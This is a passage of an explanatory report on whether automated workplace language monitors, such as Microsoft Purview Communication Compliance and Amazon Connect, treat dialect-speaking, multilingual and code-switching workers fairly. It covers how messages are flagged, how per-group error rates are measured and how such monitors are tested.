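# Fairness of automated language monitoring for multilingual and code-switching workers

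## How a workplace language monitor works

A workplace language monitor is software that scans workers' emails, chat messages and calls for language the employer forbids, such as swearing, threats or harassment. The software flags a small part of what workers write or say. A manager or compliance officer then reviews that part and decides whether to do nothing, give a warning or open a formal investigation.

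Language monitoring software flags some harmless messages and misses some abusive ones. The fairness question is whether these mistakes affect some workers more than others, particularly those who speak a minority dialect, work in more than one language, or mix languages in a single sentence. Answering it requires knowing how a message is processed between the sender and the reviewer, because errors can enter at each step and some steps follow different rules for different languages. Microsoft Purview Communication Compliance, the monitoring tool in Microsoft's office suite, is a convenient example because Microsoft publishes how most of its steps work.

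### Why employers monitor

Employers monitor workers' language for several reasons. Financial firms look for signs of collusion or stock manipulation because their regulators expect it, and companies of all kinds worry about leaked secrets. Noetzold, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) describe a research prototype that scans what employees type in *A microservices-based endpoint monitoring platform with predictive NLP models*. They justify it by citing both the cost of data breaches and the psychological harm that hateful language does to staff.

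Among employers' reasons for monitoring language, harassment matters most for fairness. Microsoft presents detecting and acting on harassment as part of complying with a company's own policies and standards. Some countries also legally require employers to act against it. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Communications Compliance Takes New Look at Employee Interaction* connects the product with Japan's "power harassment" law, which took effect for large companies in 2020 and requires employers to take steps against bullying by people with power over others at work.

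A workplace language monitor can harm workers by missing abuse as well as by flagging harmless messages. A monitor that flagged nobody would never wrongly accuse a sender, but it would not help a worker whose supervisor abuses her by chat every evening. In a multilingual workplace, both errors can affect the same person. For example, a filter that does not cover Tagalog may flag a Filipino nurse's jokes in English but miss the messages of someone who harasses her in Tagalog.

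### The terms

A dialect is a variety of a language that people of a region or social group share, with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. African American English (AAE), spoken mainly by Black Americans, is a dialect of English with consistent grammatical rules. For example, the "be" in "she be working late" marks a habitual action, so the sentence means that she usually works late.

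Code-switching means alternating between two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, as in "Mándame el report before lunch, porfa" (send me the report before lunch, please). Researchers call such text code-mixed. Many people also write romanised text, which uses Latin letters instead of a language's usual script, as in "Kal milte hain", Hindi for "see you tomorrow".

The forbidden categories also need careful definition. Microsoft defines profanity as "expressions that embarrass most people", a threat as language about committing violence or doing physical damage to a person or property, and harassment as offensive conduct that targets people for traits such as race, religion, gender, age or disability. Profanity and harassment don't always occur together. "The fucking scanner died again and I have forty boxes left" contains profanity, but it is aimed at a machine. "Nobody wants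 a woman your age running this shift" attacks a colleague for her sex and age without using any word that an employer would put on a list of banned words. A monitor built to find profanity will catch people who swear but miss people who bully without swearing.

Even Microsoft's descriptions of harassment differ. Its list of classifiers includes gender, sexual orientation, age and disability among the protected traits, while its guide to policies lists only race, colour, religion and national origin. Under the shorter definition, the remark about a woman's age does not count as harassment. The definition of profanity depends on who "most people" are, and a word that goes unnoticed among speakers of one dialect may embarrass speakers of another.

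Toxicity, the most common term in research, is broader and vaguer than either. A toxicity classifier scores how likely a text is to be abusive or offensive. The complaint about the scanner could well score higher than the insult to the shift leader. An employer that buys a toxicity score and uses it to enforce a harassment policy is unknowingly checking for toxicity instead of harassment.

### One message, from keyboard to queue

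When a warehouse worker sends the complaint about the scanner to a colleague in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, the monitoring software checks it against a policy that an administrator has already written. The policy sets whose messages the software scans, on which channels, and whether it covers incoming, outgoing or internal traffic. Besides Teams, a policy can cover email, Microsoft's workplace social network Viva Engage, and outside apps such as WhatsApp. The software scans messages every hour, so the colleague has probably read the complaint before the software scans it. If the message matches the policy, the software stores a copy, by default for a year.

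Three kinds of detector can produce a match. The oldest is a word list, which Microsoft calls a keyword dictionary. It accepts terms in any language and matches them exactly, regardless of what the sentence is about. The second is a pretrained classifier for a category such as profanity or threat. The third, and newest, runs on a large language model and assigns each message a severity in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A guard model is a language model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

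The system acts only when a score reaches a set threshold. Microsoft sets this threshold at severity 4 for its language-model classifiers. The profanity, threat and harassment classifiers leave the severity column empty, so reviewers have no severity score for the matches these classifiers find.

Noetzold and colleagues write the arithmetic out. Their prototype watches for five signals: a prohibited word, a positive result from a hate-speech classifier, a visit to a blocked site, a suspicious program and a vulnerable network port. Each signal *x* is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each has a weight *w* that reflects its importance. The risk score is the weighted sum:

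S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

The system sends an alert when S reaches a threshold τ. Suppose the employer gives a prohibited word a weight of 1, gives a hate-speech result a weight of 2, and sets τ at 2. The complaint about the scanner contains a prohibited word and scores 1, so the system sends no alert. If the classifier also mistakes the complaint for hate speech, the score rises to 3 and the system sends an alert with a screenshot and a list of the programs running on the worker's computer. If the employer lowers τ to 1, every prohibited word triggers an alert, regardless of the classifier's result. Whether a message triggers an alert therefore depends on the list, the classifier and the threshold together, and if the classifier misreads one dialect more often than another, S will be wrong more often for messages in that dialect. The prototype's classifiers averaged 87% accuracy, but that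 average doesn't show whose messages they misclassified.

Microsoft's system puts matches in a queue for review, though a policy can send only a random sample. The template for inappropriate text sends all matches, and the one for financial compliance sends 10%. Petri warns that too high a percentage can create a huge load for reviewers. By default, the system raises a formal alert only after four matches within 60 minutes.

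### Which languages the monitor covers

The profanity, threat and harassment classifiers cover 12 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. The discrimination classifier covers only English. The classifiers also skip messages below a minimum length, which Microsoft sets by language.

| Language of the message | Minimum for profanity | Minimum for threat and harassment | Discrimination classifier | Highlighting of trigger words |
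|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 words | 3 words | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish | 6 words | 6 words | No | No |
| Arabic, Chinese (simplified and traditional), Korean | 12 words | 12 words | No | No |
| Any other language | Not covered | Not covered | No | No |

Because the minimum word count varies by language, a threat can meet it in one language and fall short in another. "I will kill you" has four words, enough for the English threat classifier. The same threat in Spanish, "Te voy a matar", also has four, but the Spanish minimum is six. Arabic can express the threat in one word, but its minimum is 12. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, and Microsoft's table gives no rule for counting words in these languages.

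For short messages, Microsoft recommends a custom keyword dictionary. This closes part of the gap, but it leaves short Spanish or Arabic messages to the crudest of the three detectors, which matches words without regard to context. It also requires someone at the company who knows how people swear in Arabic and how they spell it. Microsoft's *Best practices for managing the volume of alerts in communication compliance* advises administrators to find out which keywords cause the most matches and then check whether those keywords have high false-positive rates. An employer that skips this check may miss more abuse and flag more harmless messages in Spanish than in English.

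Microsoft's *Advanced trainable classifiers to detect workplace safety scenarios* (2024) describes the newer language-model classifiers as working in over 100 languages. However, Microsoft specifically trained and tested the underlying service's models in eight languages (English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese). It warns that quality might vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing. The eight do not include Arabic, Dutch and Korean, which are on the older classifiers' list. The new classifiers do not replace the old ones because they have no category for profanity and do not scan email.

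### What happens to a mixed-language message

Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts* comes closest to explaining which language's rules apply when a worker code-switches. It states that the system labels a message by the language of most of its text, so a message with more German than Italian counts as German.

Microsoft gives this rule, though, when describing a filter that reviewers use to sort messages after a match. It does not say whether the same label also decides which minimum length applies or which language's classifier scores the message. If a ten-word message contains seven words of Arabic and a three-word threat in English, the threat classifier skips it under the Arabic minimum of 12 words but scores it under the English minimum of three. A rule based on "most of the text" also gives no clear result for "Mándame el report before lunch, porfa",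 which has three Spanish words and three English ones.

Microsoft's *Customize policies with language-specific trainable classifier conditions* (2024), a notice sent to customers in October of that year, suggests that the language label does not select the classifier. It announced a plan to let customers choose which languages a policy's classifiers would cover, and explained that until then policies included all available language models by default, "often leading to unwanted matches". If models for several languages run on the same message, one may flag a word that is innocent in another language. For example, "Falta tóner negro en la impresora" means that the printer is out of black toner, but an English model might flag "negro". An employer would have to send test messages to find out whether Microsoft's does.

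On 28 January 2025 Microsoft told customers that it would not proceed with the planned feature "at this time". Two days later its public roadmap entry, *Customize communication compliance policies with language-specific trainable classifier conditions* (2024), still listed the feature as in development, with a preview due in November 2025 and full release in February 2026. Microsoft marked the entry as cancelled on 29 June 2026. An employer that used the feature to turn off Spanish and reduce false flags would also have stopped looking for abuse in Spanish. Without it, a company that gets unwanted matches has to adjust its word lists and other conditions.

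In its table of the product's limitations, Microsoft lists message recipients as the people affected by missing languages, and senders as the people affected by false positives. A worker who receives abuse in Tagalog does go unprotected if the classifier doesn't cover Tagalog. But if the models for other languages run on Tagalog messages anyway, the missing language also affects senders, whose messages may be wrongly flagged.

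### One phone call

These detectors work on text, so a call must first be transcribed. In Amazon Connect, the call-centre software of Amazon's cloud division AWS, the employer chooses whether to record the agent, the customer or both. The employer also sets the language they will speak, which AWS's *Set recording, analytics and processing behavior* says improves the transcript. Software can also detect the language. The call analytics service in AWS's *Real-time Call Analytics* identifies the dominant language on each audio channel and transcribes the speech in that language. An agent who switches between Spanish and English speaks on one channel, so the transcription follows only one of her languages, and any errors carry through to every later step as if she had said them.

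The employer's rules then run on the transcript. According to AWS's *Automatically categorize contacts by matching conversations with natural language statements*, a rule can match exact words or a pattern, such as "credit" when "card" is not next to it. After the call ends, a rule can also use a generative AI model to judge whether a statement written by a manager, such as "The agent insulted the customer", is true or false. A match can create a task, send an email or submit an automated evaluation of the agent.

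That evaluation can be in a different language from the call. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer expands automated performance evaluations to Malay* (2026) describes a model that scores agents against criteria written in the manager's own words and can complete the assessment in English when the conversation was in Malay. This lets a company apply the same standard to all its call centres. But a manager who knows no Malay receives a score and a written justification in English and cannot check either against what the agent said.

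Teams handles meetings differently. Microsoft introduced a setting that removed the need for all participants to use one common spoken language (*Meeting organizers can enable transcription in multilingual meetings*, 2025). Since April 2026, Teams has automatically detected each speaker's language in meetings with multilingual recognition or live interpretation turned on (Microsoft, *Auto-detect spoken language in multilingual meetings*, 2026). Detection covers ten of the harassment classifier's 12 languages, all except Arabic and Dutch.

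Even with better transcripts, the harassment classifier does not cover meetings. Microsoft advertises a preview feature that detects offensive communications in Teams transcripts, but its instructions for investigators limit transcript detection to word lists, sensitive data types such as card numbers, and classifiers for financial and other regulatory matters. According to those instructions, only a word list can catch offensive speech in a meeting, and it would flag the complaint about the scanner but miss the remark about a woman's age.

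### The person who reviews the flag

Microsoft's main safeguard against false flags is human review. Microsoft states that the system takes no automatic action before an investigator has reviewed the message. The investigator sees pseudonyms instead of names, which Microsoft intends as a protection against bias. For a Teams chat, the software first shows up to five messages on either side of the match, and the investigator can load up to 20 on either side. That context should be enough to judge the complaint about the scanner. The investigator closes the match as misclassified or decides that the rules allow swearing at equipment, and the worker never learns about the match.

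If the investigator agrees with the flag, Microsoft's listed options include tagging the message as noncompliant, emailing the sender a warning, passing the case to a colleague, opening a legal investigation file and removing the message from Teams. The sender of a removed message receives a notice that names the policy condition, along with the original text.

The quality of this check also depends on the language of the message. The software highlights the words that triggered the classifier in English messages, but not in Spanish or Korean ones. An investigator who does not read the language works from a machine translation of the message and the messages around it. Reviewers can report misclassified items to Microsoft to help improve the older classifiers. They cannot yet do this for the language-model classifiers, which are the only ones that support languages beyond the 12.

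The investigator can also see how many policy matches a worker has had and what reviewers did about them. A notification appears when the software detects repeated behaviour towards the same recipient over 30 days. Microsoft does not explain whether the total excludes matches that a reviewer marked as misclassified. If it includes them, a worker whose dialect or second language often triggers the classifier will look like a repeat offender to the next person who opens a case.

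An employer can link the monitor to Insider Risk Management, a separate Microsoft product that watches for staff who might steal data or sabotage systems. Microsoft says the insider-risk policy then automatically covers anyone who sends five or more messages within 24 hours that the threat, harassment or discrimination classifiers mark as potentially risky. This can happen before anyone has reviewed the messages. The worker has not been disciplined, but the company now also watches her other activity for signs of risk, and five false flags in a day are enough to trigger this.

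## Measuring whether the monitor treats groups of workers differently

To compare how a monitor treats two groups of workers, a tester first needs messages whose correct answer is known. People who understand the language read each message and decide whether it is abusive, and the tester sets their decisions beside the monitor's flags. This gives four counts for each group:

- C (caught): abusive messages that the monitor flags
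- M (missed): abusive messages that it does not flag
- F (false flags): harmless messages that it flags
- L (left alone): harmless messages that it does not flag

### Five measures, and whom each error hurts

| Measure | Formula | Who suffers when it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate | F ÷ (F + L) | The sender, who comes under suspicion for a harmless message |
| Miss rate | M ÷ (M + C) | The target of the abuse, who gets no help |
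| Precision | C ÷ (C + F) | Senders, because most flags are wrong, and targets, because real abuse sits in a pile of false flags |
| Review rate | messages sent to a reviewer ÷ all messages | The sender, whose messages a stranger reads |
| Flip rate | pairs with two different outcomes ÷ all pairs | The worker whose way of writing changes the outcome |

Measuring the flip rate requires pairs of messages with the same meaning in two language forms, such as English and a Tamil–English mix. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) uses the flip rate alongside the false-flag, miss and review rates for a system that can allow a message, flag it or send it to a person. In such a system, a harmless message sent to review does not count as a false flag, so a vendor can lower the false-flag rate by sending more messages to reviewers. If a policy in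 Microsoft's product queues every match for a reviewer, the review rate is (C + F) divided by all messages.

False flags usually hurt the sender of a message, while misses usually hurt its target. A tester should therefore count false flags by the sender's group, and misses by the target's group as well as the sender's. If the monitor misses a supervisor's abuse of a Filipino nurse in English, a table sorted only by sender would count that miss under the supervisor's group.

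Suppose two groups each send 10,000 messages, 1% of them abusive. The monitor catches 80% of the abuse in both groups, but its false-flag rate is 5% for Group A and 10% for Group B. Every flag goes to a reviewer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages caught | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 10% |
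| Precision | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| Review rate | 5.75% | 10.7% |

Even with a 5% false-flag rate, about six in seven of Group A's flags are wrong, because harmless messages outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1. In Group B, about 12 in 13 are wrong. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99% of these messages correctly.

The gap can grow when the employer counts flags per worker. Microsoft's insider-risk link, for example, applies to anyone with five flagged messages in 24 hours. Suppose a worker sends 40 harmless messages in a day and the monitor errs on each one independently. At a 5% false-flag rate, her chance of at least five false flags is about 5%. At 10%, it is about 37%, so doubling the error rate per message makes her more than seven times as likely to reach the threshold. Real errors are less independent because a worker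 repeats her habits of speech. An employer with such a rule should therefore also count how many workers in each group reach the threshold without having written anything abusive.

All these measures depend on the threshold. Testers use the AUC (area under the curve) to see whether a monitor can tell abuse from harmless talk at any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen abusive message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If the AUC is high in both English and Spanish but the false-flag rates differ, Spanish messages probably just score higher overall, and a different threshold may fix that. If the AUC is low in Spanish, changing the threshold won't fix the problem. An employer needs the raw scores to calculate the AUC, and Microsoft's older classifiers do not give reviewers a severity score.

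### Equal error rates or equal precision

Equal treatment has two common definitions. The first is equal error rates, meaning that a harmless message has the same chance of being flagged, and an abusive message the same chance of being missed, whichever group the sender belongs to. The second is equal precision, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group. Workers have more reason to care about error rates, while a reviewer deciding how seriously to take a flag has more reason to care about precision.

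The two definitions collided in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true of the same tool. The measures obey an equation in which *p* is the base rate, here the share of messages that are abusive:

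false-flag rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates *p*, they cannot have both the same false-flag rate and the same miss rate. In the court data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Abuse at work is much rarer, but the conflict does not go away, because what matters is the ratio between the groups. Keep Group A as before and suppose that 2% of Group B's messages are abusive. The employer then has three options for Group B:

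| | Miss rate | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (1% abusive) | 20% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Group B (2% abusive), equal error rates | 20% | 5% | 24.6% |
| Group B, equal precision and miss rate | 20% | 10.1% | 13.9% |
| Group B, equal precision and false-flag rate | 60.4% | 5% | 13.9% |

If Group B sends one more abusive message per hundred than Group A, the monitor can give both groups' flags the same precision only by flagging twice as large a share of Group B's harmless messages as of Group A's, or by missing three times as large a share of its abusive ones. *Fairness Metrics: A Comparative Analysis* (2020) states that miss rates and precision can both be equal when base rates differ, but only if false-flag rates are unequal.

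*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It sets three conditions. Of the messages that score 0.7, for example, 70% should be abusive in each group. The average score of harmless messages should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of abusive messages. All three conditions can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of abusive messages. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human readers would not remove the conflict.

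However, a vendor cannot use these theorems to excuse the disparity in the first example. Both groups in that example had a base rate of 1%, so equal error rates and equal precision were possible together. Group B had worse error rates and worse precision because the monitor interpreted that group's messages less accurately.

When base rates differ, Chouldechova's analysis of penalties gives a reason to put error rates first. She found that, among people who did nothing wrong, the difference in average penalty between groups equals the size of the penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. Equal precision does not close that gap, and she suggests that giving it up may be the better choice in at least some cases. The argument is strong for a workplace monitor, since the complaint is that harmless speech gets some workers into trouble. The employer should still publish precision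 by group, because reviewers will act on it even if no one tells them what it is.

All of this assumes that the labels are right. Chouldechova warns that court data record who got caught, not who reoffended. Workplace labels can also be wrong. In the first example, if a reviewer who does not know Group B's dialect wrongly confirms 99 of its 990 false flags, Group B appears to have 179 correct flags out of 1,070. That is a precision of 16.7%, which is better than Group A's, and Group B's base rate appears to double to 2%. The reviewer's mistakes make the monitor look more accurate for the group it treats worse, and make that group look more abusive.

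### Building the test set

An employer cannot get all these measures from the monitor's own records. Reviewers mostly see what the monitor flagged, so the employer can calculate precision from their decisions but learn little about misses. In the example, Group A has 9,425 unflagged messages, of which 20 are abusive. Someone who read 1,000 of them at random would find about two abusive messages. A practical solution is to run a test set, a collection of harmless and abusive sentences, through the monitor under the policy the employer actually uses.

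A test set also has an artificial base rate, which affects precision. If half the test sentences are abusive, the monitor in the example has a precision of 94% for Group A and 89% for Group B. With the same error rates, precision was 13.9% and 7.5% when 1% of messages were abusive. The tester should take the error rates from the test set, estimate the workplace base rate separately, and calculate precision from the two.

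Sabadin, Harding and Kingston set out a protocol for such tests in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). All three have an interest in a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, but the protocol applies to any product, and they publish the code for their statistics. They ask for sentences that native speakers have written or checked, because a translated sentence tests how the system handles translation. Each harmful sentence should have a harmless counterpart that shares as much of its wording as possible. Some of the harmful sentences should contain no offensive words, so that a monitor that only matches words against a list cannot pass.

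For a workplace, the tester needs to vary two things at once, the meaning and the language form:

| | Harmless | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| English | I'm going to kill you if you finish the coffee | I'm going to kill you if you talk to HR |
| Spanish | Te voy a matar si te acabas el café | Te voy a matar si hablas con Recursos Humanos |
| Mixed | Te voy a matar if you finish the coffee | Te voy a matar if you talk to HR |

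Comparing the sentences in a row tests whether the monitor distinguishes a joke from a threat. Comparing the sentences in a column gives the flip rate, which shows whether the monitor treats the same meaning alike in each form. The flip rate isn't enough to judge a monitor by itself, because a monitor that flags all six sentences has a flip rate of zero even though it flags jokes as well as threats.

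The test sentences should resemble messages from the monitored workplace. Most public test suites consist of statements about ethnic, religious or other social groups, which few people write in work messages. Everyday messages, such as shift swaps, complaints about equipment, teasing, and arguments over who left the pallets in the aisle, are better material. Some sentences should be very short, because workers write short messages and Microsoft's classifiers skip those below a minimum length, which varies by language. The test should count a skipped threat as a miss.

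Machines can produce matched pairs far more cheaply than people. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues started with 7,838 labelled English examples and used software to rewrite examples in a mix of Tamil and English. They inspected 500 random pairs by hand and filtered out about 1,000 candidates, roughly a quarter of the software's output, for faults such as changed meaning or garbled text. That left 3,017 test pairs. In one of them, "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" became "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous". The monitor allowed the English version and flagged the mixed one. A fluent speaker might never put it that way, so the monitor could have reacted to the Tamil or to the clumsy rewriting. They treat the set as a controlled stress test, not as an estimate of what happens to natural messages. They also note that filtering may have removed the messiest examples,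 which are the kind a monitor has to handle in real chats. An employer can use machine drafts to save time, but speakers should rewrite them until they sound right.

The people who label the sentences should know the language variety and the workplace. An outsider may mistake ordinary dialect for hostility, which would bias the test's labels. Even insiders disagree, and in the public data that Sabadin and colleagues used, native speakers had labelled 55% of the French harmless contrast cases as hateful. The tester should have several people label each sentence independently, record who they were and how they settled disagreements, and report results for disputed sentences separately. The employer should fix the threshold before the test and keep the sentences from the vendor, who might otherwise train the system on them.

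### Sorting workers into groups without guessing their race

Measuring error rates by group requires knowing which workers belong to each group, and many employers do not know their workers' race or first language. Some would rather not hold such data, and workers may not want to give it to the department that monitors them.

One tempting shortcut is to guess. Health researchers in the United States often use a method that combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each of six groups. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, studied what happens when analysts use such guesses to compare an algorithm's error rates. Each person counts towards each group in proportion to the estimated probability. For the false-flag rate of group *a*, with πᵢ as the probability that the sender of message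 *i* belongs to it, the estimate is:

(sum of πᵢ over false flags) ÷ (sum of πᵢ over all harmless messages)

The estimate is generally wrong unless the probabilities are right. The size of the error depends on whether the guesses err differently for flagged and unflagged messages.

Random errors in guessing workers' groups tend to make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. If two equally large groups have actual false-flag rates of 5% and 10%, and one in five workers from each is put in the wrong group, the measured rates will be 6% and 9%. The measured gap is then three points instead of five.

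Software that guesses a worker's dialect from her messages can err in the opposite direction, overstating the gap between groups. Suppose speakers of a dialect write 1,000 harmless messages. The monitor flags 20% of the 300 with strong dialect features and 5% of the other 700, so the true rate is 9.5%. If the dialect detector recognises only those 300, the measured rate is 20%. If the rate for everyone else is 5%, the measured gap is 15 percentage points, while the true gap is 4.5. The detector and the monitor react to the same words, so their errors are correlated, and Wastvedt and colleagues' result predicts a large bias in this situation.

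Wastvedt and colleagues consider self-reported data the best source, though they note that it is often incomplete and that the gaps are often not random. For analysts who can only estimate the probability that a worker belongs to a group, they propose a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst assumes a range of plausible errors in those probabilities, recalculates the rate for each, and reports the whole range. If the gap between groups disappears at one end of the range, the data are not enough to establish whether the gap is real.

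The employer can avoid most of this by using a test set and grouping sentences instead of workers. The people who write the sentences know which variety each one is in, so nobody has to record any worker's race. The method also works for very small groups, because a hospital with three Tagalog-speaking nurses can still test the monitor on hundreds of Tagalog sentences.

The test set does not include data on how often each group of workers uses each variety at work. An anonymous, voluntary survey could provide a rough estimate. If 30% of a group's messages are in a variety with a 10% false-flag rate and the rest are in one with a 5% rate, the group's overall rate is 6.5%. A legal claim about race or national origin concerns people rather than language varieties, so it will usually need this calculation.

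### Telling a real gap from chance

Suppose the monitor flags 10 of 100 harmless Korean sentences. The true rate could easily be higher or lower than 10%, and a confidence interval gives the plausible range. The usual textbook 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this interval on simulated data and found it too narrow for small test sets. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If the monitor makes no errors in the test, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero.

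They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which statistical software calculates in one line. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The added terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep it from shrinking to zero width when *p* is zero. The interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4% for 10 flags in 100 sentences, and from 0% to 3.7% for no flags in 100.

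Comparing many groups brings a further trap. A natural headline figure is the gap between the best-served and worst-served group, but chance alone produces a gap. Sabadin and colleagues simulated monitors with a true error rate of 10% in every group and recorded the average gap, in percentage points:

| Groups compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
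|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

An employer that ranks ten languages by their observed rates will always find a worst one, even if the monitor treats them all equally. With 100 cases per language and a true rate of 10%, the expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is 9.2 points. A rough calculation gives about nine points, because each observed rate has a standard deviation of three points and the highest and lowest of ten such rates lie about three standard deviations apart on average.

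Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the problem affects many of the summary measures in common fairness software, and that it is worst when some groups are small. They propose measuring the variance of the error rates across all groups instead of the gap between the highest and lowest. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the groups' average sampling variance, so the tester can subtract the part due to chance. Their final version also corrects for noise from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the tester's data. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations of ten groups, the uncorrected bootstrap's 95% interval for the best-to-worst gap never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of ten points only 64% to 76% of the time.

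Some analysts leave out small groups because the estimates for them are noisy. Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalise people who are already marginal. Testers who use a written test set have little justification for leaving these groups out, since they can commission more sentences.

To judge whether an observed gap is larger than chance would produce, Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test. For false flags it works like this:

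1. Take all the harmless test sentences and record the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false-flag rates.
2. Shuffle the results (flagged or not flagged) at random among the sentences, keeping the number of sentences in each group the same.
3. Calculate the gap again, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

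If 150 of 5,000 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.03, so a monitor that treats the groups alike would rarely produce a gap that large. The average gap across the shuffles is the gap expected by chance, and the tester can report how much the real gap exceeds it.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that a difference in base rates between the groups can distort the test's result if the tester shuffles harmful and harmless cases together. Shuffling the two kinds separately avoids this. For more complicated measures such as the AUC, they recommend dividing the difference between two groups by its estimated standard error before shuffling. Otherwise the test may indicate a difference in fairness when the groups differ only in how variable their scores are.

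The tester should also shuffle similar sentences together as a single block. Twenty versions of "I'm going to kill you if you finish the coffee", each with a different drink, are hardly more informative than one. In Sabadin and colleagues' worked example, each language had only about 20 sentence templates for one type of hate, and the gap to expect from chance was about 1.7 times as large as with independent sentences. It is better to pay for 200 different sentences than for ten sentences in 20 versions each.

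Matched pairs make a comparison more precise. A sentence that is hard to judge is usually hard in both forms, and Bowyer and colleagues explain that this shared difficulty cancels out when the tester compares results pair by pair. Suppose the monitor flags 20 of 400 harmless sentences in standard English and 40 of the same 400 in a dialect. It flags both versions in 12 pairs, only the dialect version in 28, and only the standard version in 8. Its decision therefore differs between the two versions in 36 of 400 pairs, a flip rate of 9%. McNemar's test, which Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues use for their pairs, leaves out the pairs with matching outcomes and measures how far the other 36 are from an even split. A split as uneven as 28 to 8 would occur by chance about once in 800 tests. If the split had been 18 to 18, the flip rate would still have been 9%, but the monitor would have been unreliable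 without favouring either form.

### How many sentences are enough

Sabadin and colleagues also calculated how large a test must be. When the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is ten points higher. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 cases per group. These numbers hardly change between five groups and 20, but each type of error needs its own set of cases for every group. An employer that tests five language varieties for false flags, missed threats and missed harassment has 15 combinations to cover, so it needs about 3,000 sentences to detect ten-point differences and 12,000 to detect five-point ones.

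Many employers won't be able to test 12,000 sentences, and they should be cautious when a smaller test finds no difference between groups. In the worked example, the rates for Group A and Group B are 5% and 10%, a difference of only five percentage points. With 200 unpaired harmless sentences per group, a standard test would miss that difference about half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" means little unless the employer also states how large a difference its test could have detected.

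Rare errors need even more cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug trials, recommends the rule of three when a trial produces no cases of a feared side effect. If an event does not occur in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. This limit is the rate *r* that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no events, found by solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. If the monitor flags none of 1,000 harmless messages, the upper 95% limit on its rate of false flags is therefore about 0.3%.

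If a monitor raises no false flags on 1,000 harmless messages, its true false-flag rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%. At a company whose workers send 100,000 harmless messages a day, that would mean up to 300 false flags daily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, the rule also applies to subgroups, for which the upper limit is much higher. If only 50 of the 1,000 messages were in Tagalog, the false-flag rate for Tagalog could be as high as 6%.

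## Checking for over-flagging of African American English and other dialects

Most research on dialect and toxicity classifiers concerns African American English (AAE). In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran pairs of phrases from the linguist Arthur Spears through Perspective, Alphabet's toxicity-scoring service. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, although "his ass" can simply mean "him" in AAE and speakers of the dialect do not find the sentence toxic. A dispatcher might type the second sentence about a missing driver.

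*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective was long the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service, after which auditors will be unable to repeat the tests that used it. Those tests are still worth knowing because the causes of the scores are not unique to Perspective.

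### How the bias enters

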